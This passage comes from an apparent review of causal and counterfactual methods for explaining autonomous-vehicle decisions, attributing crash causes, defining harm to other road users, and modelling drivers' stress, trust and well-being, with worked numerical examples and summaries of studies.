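In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down, and the ego vehicle changes lanes. To explain this, CEMA simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued from a point before the lane change, with the other cars pursuing different goals, and records whether the ego vehicle changes lanes in each. A regression then ranks the other cars' actions as causes by how well they predict the lane change. CEMA also compares the average rewards with and without the lane change to find its purpose. The resulting explanation is that changing lanes would save time, because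 the other car was slower and was braking to turn right.

SimCARSv2 tests whether a single action was necessary, while CEMA ranks many possible causes by how strongly they correlate with the decision. Correlation is better evidence of causation here than in recorded traffic, because the simulator varies what the other cars do. CEMA also does not have to infer the ego vehicle's goals, since it can run the real planner. To explain a human driver's action in the same way, it would need a model of that driver, and would face the same difficulty as SimCARSv2.

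Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA identified the same causes as experts in four simulated scenarios, including one with 20 cars. When 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale, CEMA's scored at least as high as the best ones written by other participants. People who had read explanations reported slightly more trust in autonomous vehicles than people who had not, but they had read both CEMA's and human-written ones. These ratings measure whether an explanation is convincing, and a false explanation can also be convincing.

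*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called AXIS. In AXIS, a language model queries the simulator about what would happen if a car were absent, or if a driver had turned at a certain moment, and uses the results to write an explanation. Across ten scenarios, this raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for each of the five language models tested. Another language model judged the explanations, so the result is weaker evidence than a check against known causes.

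Two papers from 2026 also avoid modelling a human driver's choice. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects from simulated scenes one at a time and measures how much an autonomous vehicle's driving changes. It treats this change as the true measure of each object's relevance, although the earlier example of two cars blocking a left turn shows that removing one object at a time can mislead. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines how to predict what the ego vehicle's camera would have recorded if the vehicle had braked or accelerated instead. The paper limits the prediction to about a second after the change, when other drivers have had little time to react, which makes the task manageable but leaves out their responses.

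### Measuring influence without guessing motives

Another approach is to measure how much one driver restricts another's options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, compare the options that a person has after someone's action with those they would have had after the move normally expected in that situation:

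influence = (options after the expected move − options after the actual move) / options after the expected move

An option is a combination of how hard to accelerate or brake and in which direction, and it counts only if it avoids a collision. Suppose 80% of the possible combinations would be safe for a driver if the ego vehicle stayed in its lane, but only 20% if it cut in. The ego vehicle's influence is then (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. A value of 1 means the driver can no longer avoid a crash, and a negative value means the ego vehicle has given them more safe options.

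George and colleagues illustrate the measure with typical conflicts over space. The measure treats each road user as a point with constant acceleration, and its result depends on which move counts as expected. The simplest assumption is that a driver keeps the same speed and direction, but people often expect a driver to slow down or move over.

The measure needs no reward profile. In the earlier example, both followers slowed, though one cared mostly about speed and the other about distance. The measure gives the same value for both because the lead car left them the same options, so it cannot show that only one of them slowed because the lead car slowed.

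## When has a vehicle caused harm to another driver?

An autonomous vehicle can cause a collision without being at fault, and it can injure people while preventing a worse outcome for them. Cause, harm and fault therefore need separate tests. Most of these tests compare what happened with an alternative, and the result often depends on which alternative is chosen.

### One crash with two causes

In the overtaking example from Howard and Kunze, a red car passing a blue one collides with an oncoming green car that has sped up. Suppose the red and green cars start 300 metres apart, the red car needs six seconds in the oncoming lane at 30 m/s, and the green car is travelling at 18 m/s (all the numbers are invented). In six seconds the red car covers 180 metres and the green car 108, which leaves 12 metres between them. If the green car accelerates at 1 m/s², it covers another 18 metres in that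 time, so the two cars collide.

| Red overtakes? | Green speeds up? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The cars collide |
| Yes | No | Red gets back into its lane with 12 metres to spare |
| No | Yes | No collision |
| No | No | No collision |

Removing either action prevents the crash, so both count as causes under the but-for test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with civil claims for injury. Howard and Kunze take their version from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law.

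The test treats the two drivers equally, although most people would blame them unequally. At a closing speed of 48 m/s, a 12-metre gap closes in a quarter of a second, so the red driver took a terrible risk even if the green driver did nothing. The blue driver's slowness may also pass the test, since a faster blue car would have given the red driver no reason to overtake. Howard and Kunze accept that the share of blame also depends on the order of the actions, the local law and other circumstances.

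### A crash made from a real recording

As far as Howard knows, the highD motorway recordings contain no crashes. Howard therefore created one by changing one car's action in a recorded scene so that it moved into another lane and hit a car that had just begun to brake. Howard then used the modular SCM described earlier to simulate the scene with and without each action.

| First car merges? | Second car brakes? | What happens |
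|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The two cars collide |
| No | Yes | No collision |
| Yes | No | There is still a collision |
| No | No | The second car hits a different vehicle |

Howard and Kunze judge the merging driver more culpable. If that driver had stayed in lane, nobody would have crashed. The second driver's braking was sensible, and it was not necessary for a crash, because without it the second car would have hit someone else.

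This seems fair, but it depends on describing the outcome as "a crash". An investigator could instead ask what caused the collision between these two cars. If the second car would have hit a different vehicle had it not braked, its braking was necessary for this collision and so also passes the but-for test.

Howard also notes that the verdict fits how the scene was made, since the merge was an artificial change that did not resemble normal human driving. The experiment shows that the model can reach the expected answer in one scene, but a real crash with a disputed cause would be a harder test.

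### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a car has stalled in the middle of a junction. An ego vehicle approaches from the left and a lorry from the right, and neither brakes. The ego vehicle arrives first, wrecks the car and knocks it out of the lorry's path. If the ego vehicle had braked, the lorry would have wrecked the car a moment later. The ego vehicle's failure to brake is therefore not a but-for cause of the damage, although almost everyone would call it the cause.

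Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes Billy as only the "back-up" cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with such cases by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed while applying the but-for test. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

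1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if they keep the values they really had, changing the event prevents the outcome. (If the set is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.)
3. The event has no superfluous parts, so no smaller part of it would meet the second condition.

For the stalled car, let E = 1 if the ego vehicle fails to brake and L = 1 if the lorry does. The model also needs a variable for each impact:

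ego vehicle hits = E

lorry hits = L AND NOT ego vehicle hits

damage = ego vehicle hits OR lorry hits

The lorry did not actually hit the car. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and changes E to 0, nothing hits the car and there is no damage, so the ego vehicle's failure to brake is an actual cause. The lorry's failure is not an actual cause, because changing L to 0 leaves the ego vehicle's impact in place, and the investigator can't assume away an impact that happened. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the method as considering causality along one path while variables off the path keep their actual values.

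Suppose the ego vehicle and the lorry hit the car at the same instant, each hard enough to wreck it. Neither failure is a but-for cause, even with other facts held fixed, because the other impact would still wreck the car. Only changing both failures would prevent the damage, so under Halpern's definition the two together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The answer also depends on which variables the model contains. If an engineer leaves out the two impacts and writes only "damage = E OR L", the model treats the two accidents as identical and counts the lorry as part of the cause of damage in an accident where it touched nothing. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the general point that one event may be a cause of another in one model but not in a different model.

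Howard and Kunze use the plain but-for test and acknowledge that it leaves out this refinement. The refinement would be awkward to add to a traffic simulator, because removing the ego vehicle's impact while keeping the fact that the lorry hit nothing would mean letting the lorry drive through a stationary car.

### Harm as a comparison

A vehicle harms another driver only if it causes an outcome that is worse for them. An ego vehicle that slows to make room causes another driver to merge, but that driver benefits. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it.

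For a moving car, "without it" is ambiguous, since a car that does not change lanes must still do something else. Richens and colleagues therefore ask the investigator to name a default action for comparison. In simplified notation, the harm is:

h = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the real outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person concerned. The probability is counterfactual, so it accounts for what the real event revealed about the people involved.

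Suppose an ego vehicle cuts in, the driver behind it brakes, and a tailgater hits that driver's car, causing the driver a minor injury. Let U be 1 for no injury and 0.5 for a minor one. The default action is to stay in lane. An investigator estimates that if the ego vehicle had done so, there is an 80% chance that the driver would have been unhurt and a 20% chance that the tailgater would have caused the same injury anyway. The harm is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4.

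Counting injuries cannot replace this calculation, because two versions of a car's software could leave equal numbers of people injured while only one of them injures drivers who would otherwise have been safe. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but 10% of patients die under the second treatment who would have lived without it, and none do under the first.

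### The car that steered into a fence

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, base their definition on actual causation and replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if:

- the outcome is worse for them than the default; and
- the action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

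The action *strictly* harms them if, in addition, that alternative would not actually have led to something worse. The investigator must check this last condition without choosing any facts to hold fixed.

Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car on a highway that detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its rules allow the occupant, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. They assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the worse injury from hitting the stationary car.

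The crash into the fence pre-empted the crash into the stationary car, just as the ego vehicle pre-empted the lorry. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car, and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt. With a default of 1, the swerve therefore harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can admit that the swerve harmed Bob and argue that it was justified.

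Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the dispute is about which options belong in the model, and they do not try to settle it.

The next table applies the formula from Richens and colleagues to the same accident, with different comparisons. The 30% is invented.

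| Compared with | What would have happened to Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Severe injury | 0 |
| Doing nothing, ignoring the crash that the swerve prevented | No injury | 0.5 |
| Alerting Bob, who is certain to get past | No injury | 0.5 |
| Alerting Bob, who has a 30% chance of getting past and otherwise hits the car | 30% no injury, 70% severe injury | 0.15 |
| Braking in time | No injury | 0.5 |
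| Steering into the fence, as the software is designed to do | The same injury | 0 |

Oddly, the original example does not consider braking. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 240 metres in eight seconds, but braking at a moderate 4 m/s² would stop it in about 113 metres. If the road was dry and the brakes worked, the manufacturer's defence fails whether or not Bob is a good driver.

Bob is the car's occupant. Suppose the car had instead swerved into the next lane and injured another driver. That driver would have been unhurt if the car had done nothing, so the car strictly harmed them, however much the swerve helped Bob. Both definitions assess one person at a time. Beckers and colleagues say that simply adding up the expected harms to different people is not always appropriate.

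### Disagreements about the baseline

The last row of the table illustrates an objection from Beckers and colleagues. If a vehicle takes its default action, the formula gives zero harm whatever happens next. They describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor followed the guidelines, but the drug still harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the investigator should choose a default to suit the question, which here would be not giving the drug. This works, but the result then depends heavily on who chooses the default, and a manufacturer would naturally choose its own approved software.

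Default utilities can be influenced in the same way. If the manufacturer persuades a court that nobody in Bob's position could expect better than a minor injury, the default falls to 0.5. The outcome is then no worse than the default, so the car has not harmed Bob.

The table's second row uses a version of the formula that counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. Richens and colleagues need this version for cases such as a thief who steals one dollar and thereby stops a more effective thief from stealing two. Beckers and colleagues object that users can adjust the result by choosing which routes to count, and that no principle guides the choice. Richens and colleagues reply that an action's direct harm is different from its overall harm, and that people may want to know either.

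They also argue that the rival definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that this second sharpshooter did not fire, the rescue succeeds, so the officer counts as having harmed a soldier whom no decision could have saved. This objection is serious because the definition relies on the same step to reach the right answer about the stalled car.

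A baseline also has to distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose an ego vehicle keeps its speed and a driver on a slip road has to wait. If the default is for main-road traffic to keep going, the ego vehicle has only failed to do the driver a favour, but if local custom is to let one car in at a time, it has left the driver worse off than they could expect. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with tipping. Failing to tip a waiter harms them in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

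The formula from Richens and colleagues has a practical advantage for vehicles because it works with continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. Beckers and colleagues concede that checking their definition is computationally intractable in general, though they expect most real cases to need only a few variables. To apply it, an investigator would have to reduce a car's possible movements to a short list such as "swerve", "brake" and "alert", and Bob's case shows how much the verdict depends on that list. Neither definition supplies the utilities, which could cover fear as well as injury if someone could measure fear.

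### Measuring lost options

Feasible action-space reduction, George and colleagues' measure from the previous section, is calculated without utilities. It is the share of someone's safe options that another road user's move has removed, and it is negative if the move added options. To count the options, the researchers divide the possible accelerations into cells by strength and direction, and include a cell only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision.

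The table shows results from their simulated examples, in which the expected move was always to keep the same speed and direction.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A robot cuts across a pedestrian, who slows down | Robot on pedestrian 0.3, pedestrian on robot −0.1 |
| A follower accelerates towards a leader who is pulling away | Follower on leader 0.5, leader on follower −0.1 |
| The follower accelerates, the leader slows gently and they collide | Follower on leader 0.5, leader on follower 0.2 |
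| Two paths cross and one road user slows down | 0.1 on the other |
| Two paths cross and one road user speeds up | −0.2 on the other |
| Two road users accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third | 0 for each of them |

In the crossing-path case, speeding up clears the crossing sooner and leaves the other person more room, while slowing down blocks it for longer. The results are surprising because people tend to blame whoever speeds up.

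The measure does not depend on how the affected person responds. In another example, one road user approaches from behind and a second cuts across in front. The measure assigns them 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, whether the person between them brakes and hits the first, accelerates and hits the second, or escapes. This is useful for judging an ego vehicle because a dangerous manoeuvre gets the same score even if a skilful driver avoids the crash.

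The calculation fails in the table's last row, as George and colleagues acknowledge. The stationary road user has no safe option left, yet the calculation assigns no responsibility to either of the other two. It changes one road user's action at a time, and either of those two alone would still cause a collision. The but-for test has the same weakness when two causes are each sufficient.

Changing the expected move can even reverse a result. George and colleagues simulated one person walking towards two others, with everyone giving way a little. If people are expected to hold their course, all three count as courteous and have negative values. If everyone is expected to move to the left, the lone walker, who slows down without turning, counts as courteous to one of the other two but as restricting the second.

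These examples illustrate the measure but do not test it on real crashes. The model ignores which way a road user is facing, so a simulated car could accelerate sideways. It also ignores everything before the chosen period. If a driver was already speeding when the period began, the measure attributes none of the resulting loss of options to the decision to speed. The calculation is too slow for a car to use while driving.

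### Cause, responsibility and legal fault

George and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame or legal liability, which also depend on what the road users knew and intended. They suggest using their measure to pick out incidents with high values, which experts could then examine for fault. Under the Model Penal Code, the but-for test is likewise only one requirement, and the law that defines an offence can add others.

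Legal responsibility in Britain can depend on causing harm or on being at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer must pay for injuries in an accident that an insured automated vehicle caused while driving itself. The injured driver has to prove causation but not fault. A human motorist commits the offence of careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

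The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to automated vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard concerns whether vehicles are safe enough for the road and does not by itself settle who was at fault in a particular crash. Beckers and colleagues report that the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had recommended moving legal responsibility for a self-driving car's crashes from the person in the driving seat to the manufacturer.

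Suppose the red car in the overtaking example had been driving itself. Its pulling out was one of the two causes of the crash, and a careful and competent driver would not have pulled out with a quarter of a second to spare. The other cause was the green driver speeding up. Whether that was careless depends on whether the driver could see the red car coming, which the table of four outcomes does not show.

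A legal standard could also serve as the baseline for measuring harm. An investigator would ask how the injured person would have fared if the ego vehicle had driven as a careful and competent person would. George and colleagues mention a related proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which prescribes a proper response for each traffic situation and holds any vehicle that departs from it responsible for a resulting collision. They object that departing from the prescribed response can sometimes help other road users, and suggest instead using that response as the expected move in their own measure.

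Doing this in a simulator requires a numerical model of the careful driver. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes guidance with a simple model in which the driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk. Such a model can help to establish whether a careful driver could have avoided a car that cut in, but not whether a careful driver would have let someone merge.

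## How can effects on mental well-being be modelled?

To include fear in the previous section's formulas for harm, someone would have to measure it and work out how much of it the ego vehicle caused. Researchers have made some progress on this for people riding in autonomous vehicles. A few small studies of other drivers have had conflicting results on whether autonomous vehicles make them more or less anxious, and nobody appears to have fitted a causal model to those drivers' feelings.

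### Stress, perceived risk, trust and lasting distress

Suppose an ego vehicle cuts in five metres ahead of another driver, who brakes hard and narrowly avoids a crash. This could affect the driver's state of mind in several ways, over very different lengths of time.

| Effect | What it is | When to measure it | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in the moment | The body's reaction to a threat | The next few seconds | Heart rate, breathing, sweating |
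| Perceived risk | A judgement of how dangerous the situation was | Straight afterwards | A rating of how safe the driver felt |
| Trust | An expectation that the vehicle will help the driver stay safe when the outcome is uncertain | After each of several encounters | A rating of how much the driver trusts the vehicle |
| Lasting distress | Symptoms that persist, such as anxiety | Weeks or months later | Clinical questionnaires |

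Perceived risk can be high when physical risk is low. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues point out in *AV-PsySafe* that people may see completely safe driving as a threat if it is unusual and they cannot tell what the vehicle is going to do. The reverse also happens, since a near miss does not frighten a driver who does not notice it.

Trust depends on personality, the situation and experience, according to work that Rahmani and colleagues review. Trust recovers slowly after a failure, so one abrupt stop may outweigh many smooth journeys. A driver who trusts an autonomous vehicle too much may also leave too little room.

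Stress is also hard to separate from ordinary alertness. Stephan, Wortmann and Koch (2022), in *Understanding the Interactions Between Driving Behavior and Well-being in Daily Driving*, lent cars to ten commuters around Stuttgart for four months. Before and after each of 1,638 trips, the commuters rated their arousal (how awake they felt) and valence (how happy they felt). The researchers learned a causal graph from the data and used it to choose which variables to adjust for. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in braking raised arousal after the trip by 0.10 standard deviations. They found no significant effect of driving on happiness.

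None of the cars drove themselves. The graph also came from observational data, so a hidden common cause, such as being late for work, could still explain the result. The researchers checked for this by adding a random confounder, which barely changed the estimates, but an artificial variable may not behave like a real one. They also suggest that the effects of a traffic jam may have faded by the time the driver parked. The ratings could miss a fright halfway through a journey for the same reason.

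### Inside the vehicle and outside it

Most of the research concerns the vehicle's occupant. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), for example, 74 students in a desktop simulator rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, studied occupants in real traffic. Their field studies had 144 participants, and sensors recorded signals such as brain activity, heartbeat and breathing.

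Physiological measures may work less well for someone who is not driving. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressful events changed measures of heart rate by 0.47 standard deviations in manual driving. In autonomous driving, the change was 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significant, but this estimate came from only three studies and did not differ significantly from the estimate for manual driving. Cameras may not help much either, judging by the title of *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025).

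These findings about occupants do not transfer easily to another driver. Unlike the occupant, the driver behind did not choose the encounter and cannot see the messages shown inside the car. That driver also has to brake or steer, which can itself raise the heart rate, while the occupant may have nothing to do. Researchers can attach sensors to a volunteer in either position, but an ego vehicle on the road can monitor only its own occupant.

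### Drivers near autonomous vehicles

The most direct measurement of stress in another driver comes from *Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation* (Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put 36 people in a full-size car in a simulator and made the vehicle ahead brake hard to a stop. Each person experienced this once behind a human-driven car and once behind a car with "Self-Driving" written on the back. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which increases with sweating. From the start of braking until the vehicle ahead stopped, skin conductance had 70% more peaks per minute behind the human-driven car (p < 0.01).

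Weak wireless connections spoiled 15 of the recordings, so this result comes from 21 people. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways* (Chand, Jashami and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 70% figure but mentions only the full sample of 36. The measurement was also very short. If a car decelerates at 6 m/s² (an assumed figure), it takes about four seconds to stop from the 55 mph used in the experiment, so a single peak would count as roughly 15 per minute.

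The two cars differed in more than their label, which is a bigger problem for a causal claim. The self-driving car held its speed exactly, while the human-driven one varied by up to 5 mph. People may have been calmer because of the words on the back, or because the car had driven smoothly until it braked. The researchers randomised the order of the drives, but this cannot separate the two explanations.

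A weaker reaction is not necessarily good for the driver either. Wang and colleagues warn that it could make people more likely to run into the back of an autonomous vehicle. Six participants hit the autonomous vehicle and four hit the human-driven car, but these numbers are too small to show a difference. All six blamed themselves, while two of the other four blamed the car ahead.

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, found the opposite pattern. They showed recorded scenes over a video call to 36 drivers, whom a questionnaire had classed as aggressive, moderate or defensive (12 of each). The drivers imagined following either an autonomous or a human-driven car through a city, then rated their feelings from 0 to 8. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious (p = 0.004 and 0.006) and less comfortable behind the autonomous car, and aggressive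 drivers also felt less safe. Defensive drivers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two cars.

They conclude that the type of vehicle did not significantly influence defensive drivers. This conclusion is less certain than it appears, because the test of whether the effect of vehicle type depended on driving style was not significant (p = 0.43 for anxiety). The study included only 12 defensive drivers, so they could have reacted in the same way as other drivers without the study detecting it.

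The two studies can both be right. The Oregon car drove steadily until it braked, whereas Ma and Zhang's was programmed to be cautious and slowed down more often than some drivers expected. The Oregon study measured sweating during an emergency, while Ma and Zhang asked for ratings after ordinary city driving. "Being near an autonomous vehicle" is therefore too vague to be a variable in a causal model, which would need separate variables for how the vehicle drives and what people believe about it.

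Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, came closer to isolating the effect of believing that a car is autonomous. Thirteen people in a simulator repeatedly turned across a stream of oncoming traffic. The human-driven and autonomous cars drove identically, but the autonomous ones were yellow and had nobody visible inside, and participants had been told that these cars avoided risks and braked sooner. The researchers could predict from brain activity which kind of car a person had decided to turn in front of, with an average accuracy of 67.2%. The belief evidently made some difference, but the study measured how people weigh up a decision, not whether they were afraid.

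Communication can also change trust. In *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (Avetisyan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023), 50 people acted as drivers of ordinary cars at junctions in virtual reality. They trusted the autonomous vehicle more when messages appeared inside their own car than when messages appeared on the outside of the autonomous vehicle or there was no message. Few cars on the road today could receive such messages from another vehicle.

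Results from pedestrians are more encouraging, though pedestrians do not have to control a car. In *Ordered-logit pedestrian stress model for traffic flow with automated vehicles* (2022), pedestrians were less stressed in traffic that mixed automated and human-driven cars than in traffic with only human-driven cars. The paper attributes this to their trust in the automated vehicles' brakes.

Nobody appears to have measured lasting distress in drivers after a crash or near miss with an autonomous vehicle. Sirgabsou and colleagues mention two suitable questionnaires, the Impact of Event Scale-Revised and the Kessler 10 distress scale. To attribute any distress to automation, researchers would also need a comparison group of people who had similar near misses with human drivers. Few studies examine even repeated contact without an incident, although the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *Behavioral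 Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic* describes a German project, under way since 2023, to observe manual drivers in a simulator over a longer period.

### A hazard analysis for fear and trust

Engineers can design against a hazard before anyone knows exactly how much harm it does. Sirgabsou and colleagues, who include Lars Kunze, adapted an existing safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis for this purpose. It looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular situation, even if no part has failed. The analyst proceeds in four steps:

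1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and a safety goal for each hazard.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information they receive in return.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late or a warning that never comes.
4. Work out what could cause each of them, such as a missing sensor reading.

Their worked example is someone's first journey in a car that can drive itself on a motorway. Another vehicle merges from the right, and the car moves left to make room, but a brake fault makes it swerve from side to side. The driver asks to take over, but the car does not allow it and shows a message too generic to understand in the time available. It completes the manoeuvre without hitting anything, then swerves again as it moves back.

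A conventional analysis might count this as a success, because nobody was hurt. The table shows one loss, one hazard and one safety goal from the paper. It also gives a possible equivalent of each for a driver outside the vehicle, whom the worked case leaves out.

| | Driver inside, from the paper | Driver behind, an added example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Stress, shock or trauma | Stress, shock or trauma |
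| Hazard | The car makes a sudden manoeuvre without informing the driver | The car cuts in close ahead without signalling |
| Safety goal | The car must properly inform the driver when it makes a sudden emergency manoeuvre | The car must signal and leave a set gap, unless it has to move to avoid a crash |

Each goal receives a rating from A to D, called a Psychological Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strictly engineers must meet it. The rating depends on how common the situation is, how long the psychological effect lasts and how easily someone can control the situation. For common situations, the ratings are:

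| Duration of the effect | Easy to control | Normal | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, such as a raised heart rate | None | A | B |
| Medium, such as psychological strain | A | B | C |
| Long, such as depression or anxiety | B | C | D |

Sirgabsou and colleagues give their example a rating of A, the least strict level. They judge that lane changes are common, that the effect would be of medium duration, and that the situation is easy to control because the driver or the car has several possible manoeuvres. This last judgement is odd, since the car refused the driver's request without explanation. If the situation counts as difficult to control, the rating rises to C.

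The driver behind has even less control, because they cannot ask the ego vehicle for anything. The added example gets a B if being cut up only raises their heart rate for a while, and a C if it causes strain. The framework allows for other road users, but it assumes that people are in an average state of mind and have no earlier trauma from autonomous vehicles. A manufacturer could warn vulnerable customers, but it has no control over who drives behind the ego vehicle.

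The ratings depend on an analyst's judgement, and Sirgabsou and colleagues do not claim to have validated the framework. It can show where a design might frighten someone, but it does not calculate how likely that is or how much a different manoeuvre would reduce the fear.

### Honda's model of well-being

Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute attempted that calculation in *Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (2025). They showed 300 people recruited online simulated videos from the viewpoint of a self-driving scooter on a pavement. The scooter met a delivery robot, and one of the two could give way. They chose this setting because no formal rules determine who should yield there.

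Each participant watched two rides with two encounters each. In the first encounter, the robot either yielded to the scooter or did not. The participant then said whether they would prefer the scooter to yield to the robot in the second encounter, where it either did or did not. After every encounter, the participant answered seven questions about relations with others, satisfaction with the journey, trust and general well-being. The average of these answers was their well-being score. Participants also answered a separate question about their trust in the scooter.

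Several differences stood out:

- Participants' well-being was higher when the robot yielded to them (t = 7.65). This corresponds to about 0.6 standard deviations if the two groups were of equal size.
- They trusted the scooter more when it yielded to the robot (t = 5.54, or about 0.45 standard deviations on the same assumption).
- Both well-being and trust were higher when the scooter did what the participant wanted (t = 7.64).
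- Trust and well-being were strongly correlated (r = 0.71), although this may be partly because the well-being questions also asked about trust.

The researchers then built a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that repeats at each encounter. Its hidden variables are the participant's well-being, trust and intention, and the well-being of the other road user. It updates its estimate of the participant's state, x, after each encounter, k:

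P(x<sub>k</sub> | all evidence) ∝ P(new evidence | x<sub>k</sub>) × Σ P(x<sub>k</sub> | x<sub>k−1</sub>, actions) × P(x<sub>k−1</sub> | earlier evidence)

The sum runs over every state the participant might have been in before. The model updates its previous estimate to reflect how the latest actions would usually change the participant's state, then gives more weight to the states that fit the new evidence.

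The researchers estimated the probabilities by dividing each score into six bins and counting how often participants moved from one bin to another. They added a small constant, α, to every count so that a rare move would not get a probability of zero. In an invented example, α is 1 and 20 of the 40 participants in a bin stayed there after the robot yielded. The estimated probability of staying is (20 + 1) / (40 + 6) = 0.46, and a move that nobody made gets 1/46, or 0.02.

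In repeated tests on participants whose data were not used to fit it, the model predicted which of six bins a score would fall into. It was right 77% of the time for well-being, 67% for trust and 95% for intention. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the paper does not compare the model with a stronger baseline, such as predicting that each score stays in its previous bin.

The 95% for intention may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because the model's evidence can include both what the scooter did and whether that matched what the participant wanted. If the scooter yielded and this matched, the participant must have wanted it to yield. The paper does not specify which inputs the model received in this test, but if it received both, the intention follows logically from them.

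### From a prediction to a decision

Zahedi and colleagues turned the network into a decision rule by adding a choice (whether to yield) and a utility, the quantity that the scooter should maximise. For each action, the software multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. It then selects the action with the higher total.

| What the scooter maximises | Nothing known about the rider | Rider's wish known | Rider's previous well-being known |
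|---|---|---|---|
| Rider's well-being | Yield | Do what the rider wants | Yield, unless it was 0.18 or lower |
| Rider's trust | Yield | Do what the rider wants | Yield |

A further version takes account of the other road user and the cost of yielding, such as the energy needed to stop and start again:

utility of not yielding = rider's well-being + other's well-being

utility of yielding = rider's well-being + other's well-being − cost

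(The paper prints a plus sign before the cost, but its results make sense only if the cost is subtracted.)

Suppose yielding raises the rider's expected well-being from 0.57 to 0.66 and the other person's from 0.53 to 0.64 (invented figures), so the total rises from 1.10 to 1.30. If the penalty for yielding is 0.15, the utility of yielding is 1.15, which is above 1.10, and the scooter should yield. With a penalty of 0.25, the utility falls to 1.05 and the scooter should keep going.

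In the fitted model, yielding also stopped being the better choice at a cost of about 0.2. This threshold moved somewhat when the scooter had information about the rider's previous well-being. At costs between 0.2 and 0.4, the scooter should mostly not yield, except when the rider or the other road user was already in a very good state. This is an uncomfortable result, because people in a very good state have the least need for such consideration.

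The figure of 0.2 depends on giving both parties equal weight. If a designer counted only the rider in the example, the vehicle would stop yielding at 0.09. The figure also has no natural unit, so before a vehicle could use the rule, someone would have to decide how many seconds of delay are equivalent to 0.2 points of well-being.

### Which of the effects are causal?

In the version that considers both parties, part of the benefit of yielding goes to a delivery robot, which has no well-being to measure. Zahedi and colleagues assumed that the scooter's action would affect the robot exactly as the robot's action had affected the participant. This might be a reasonable first guess if the other road user were a person. But a driver who has to brake for an ego vehicle faces a greater physical risk than someone watching a scooter video at home.

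The model's other relationships have different kinds of support:

| Relationship | Who determined the supposed cause? |
|---|---|
| Robot yields → participant's well-being | The researchers |
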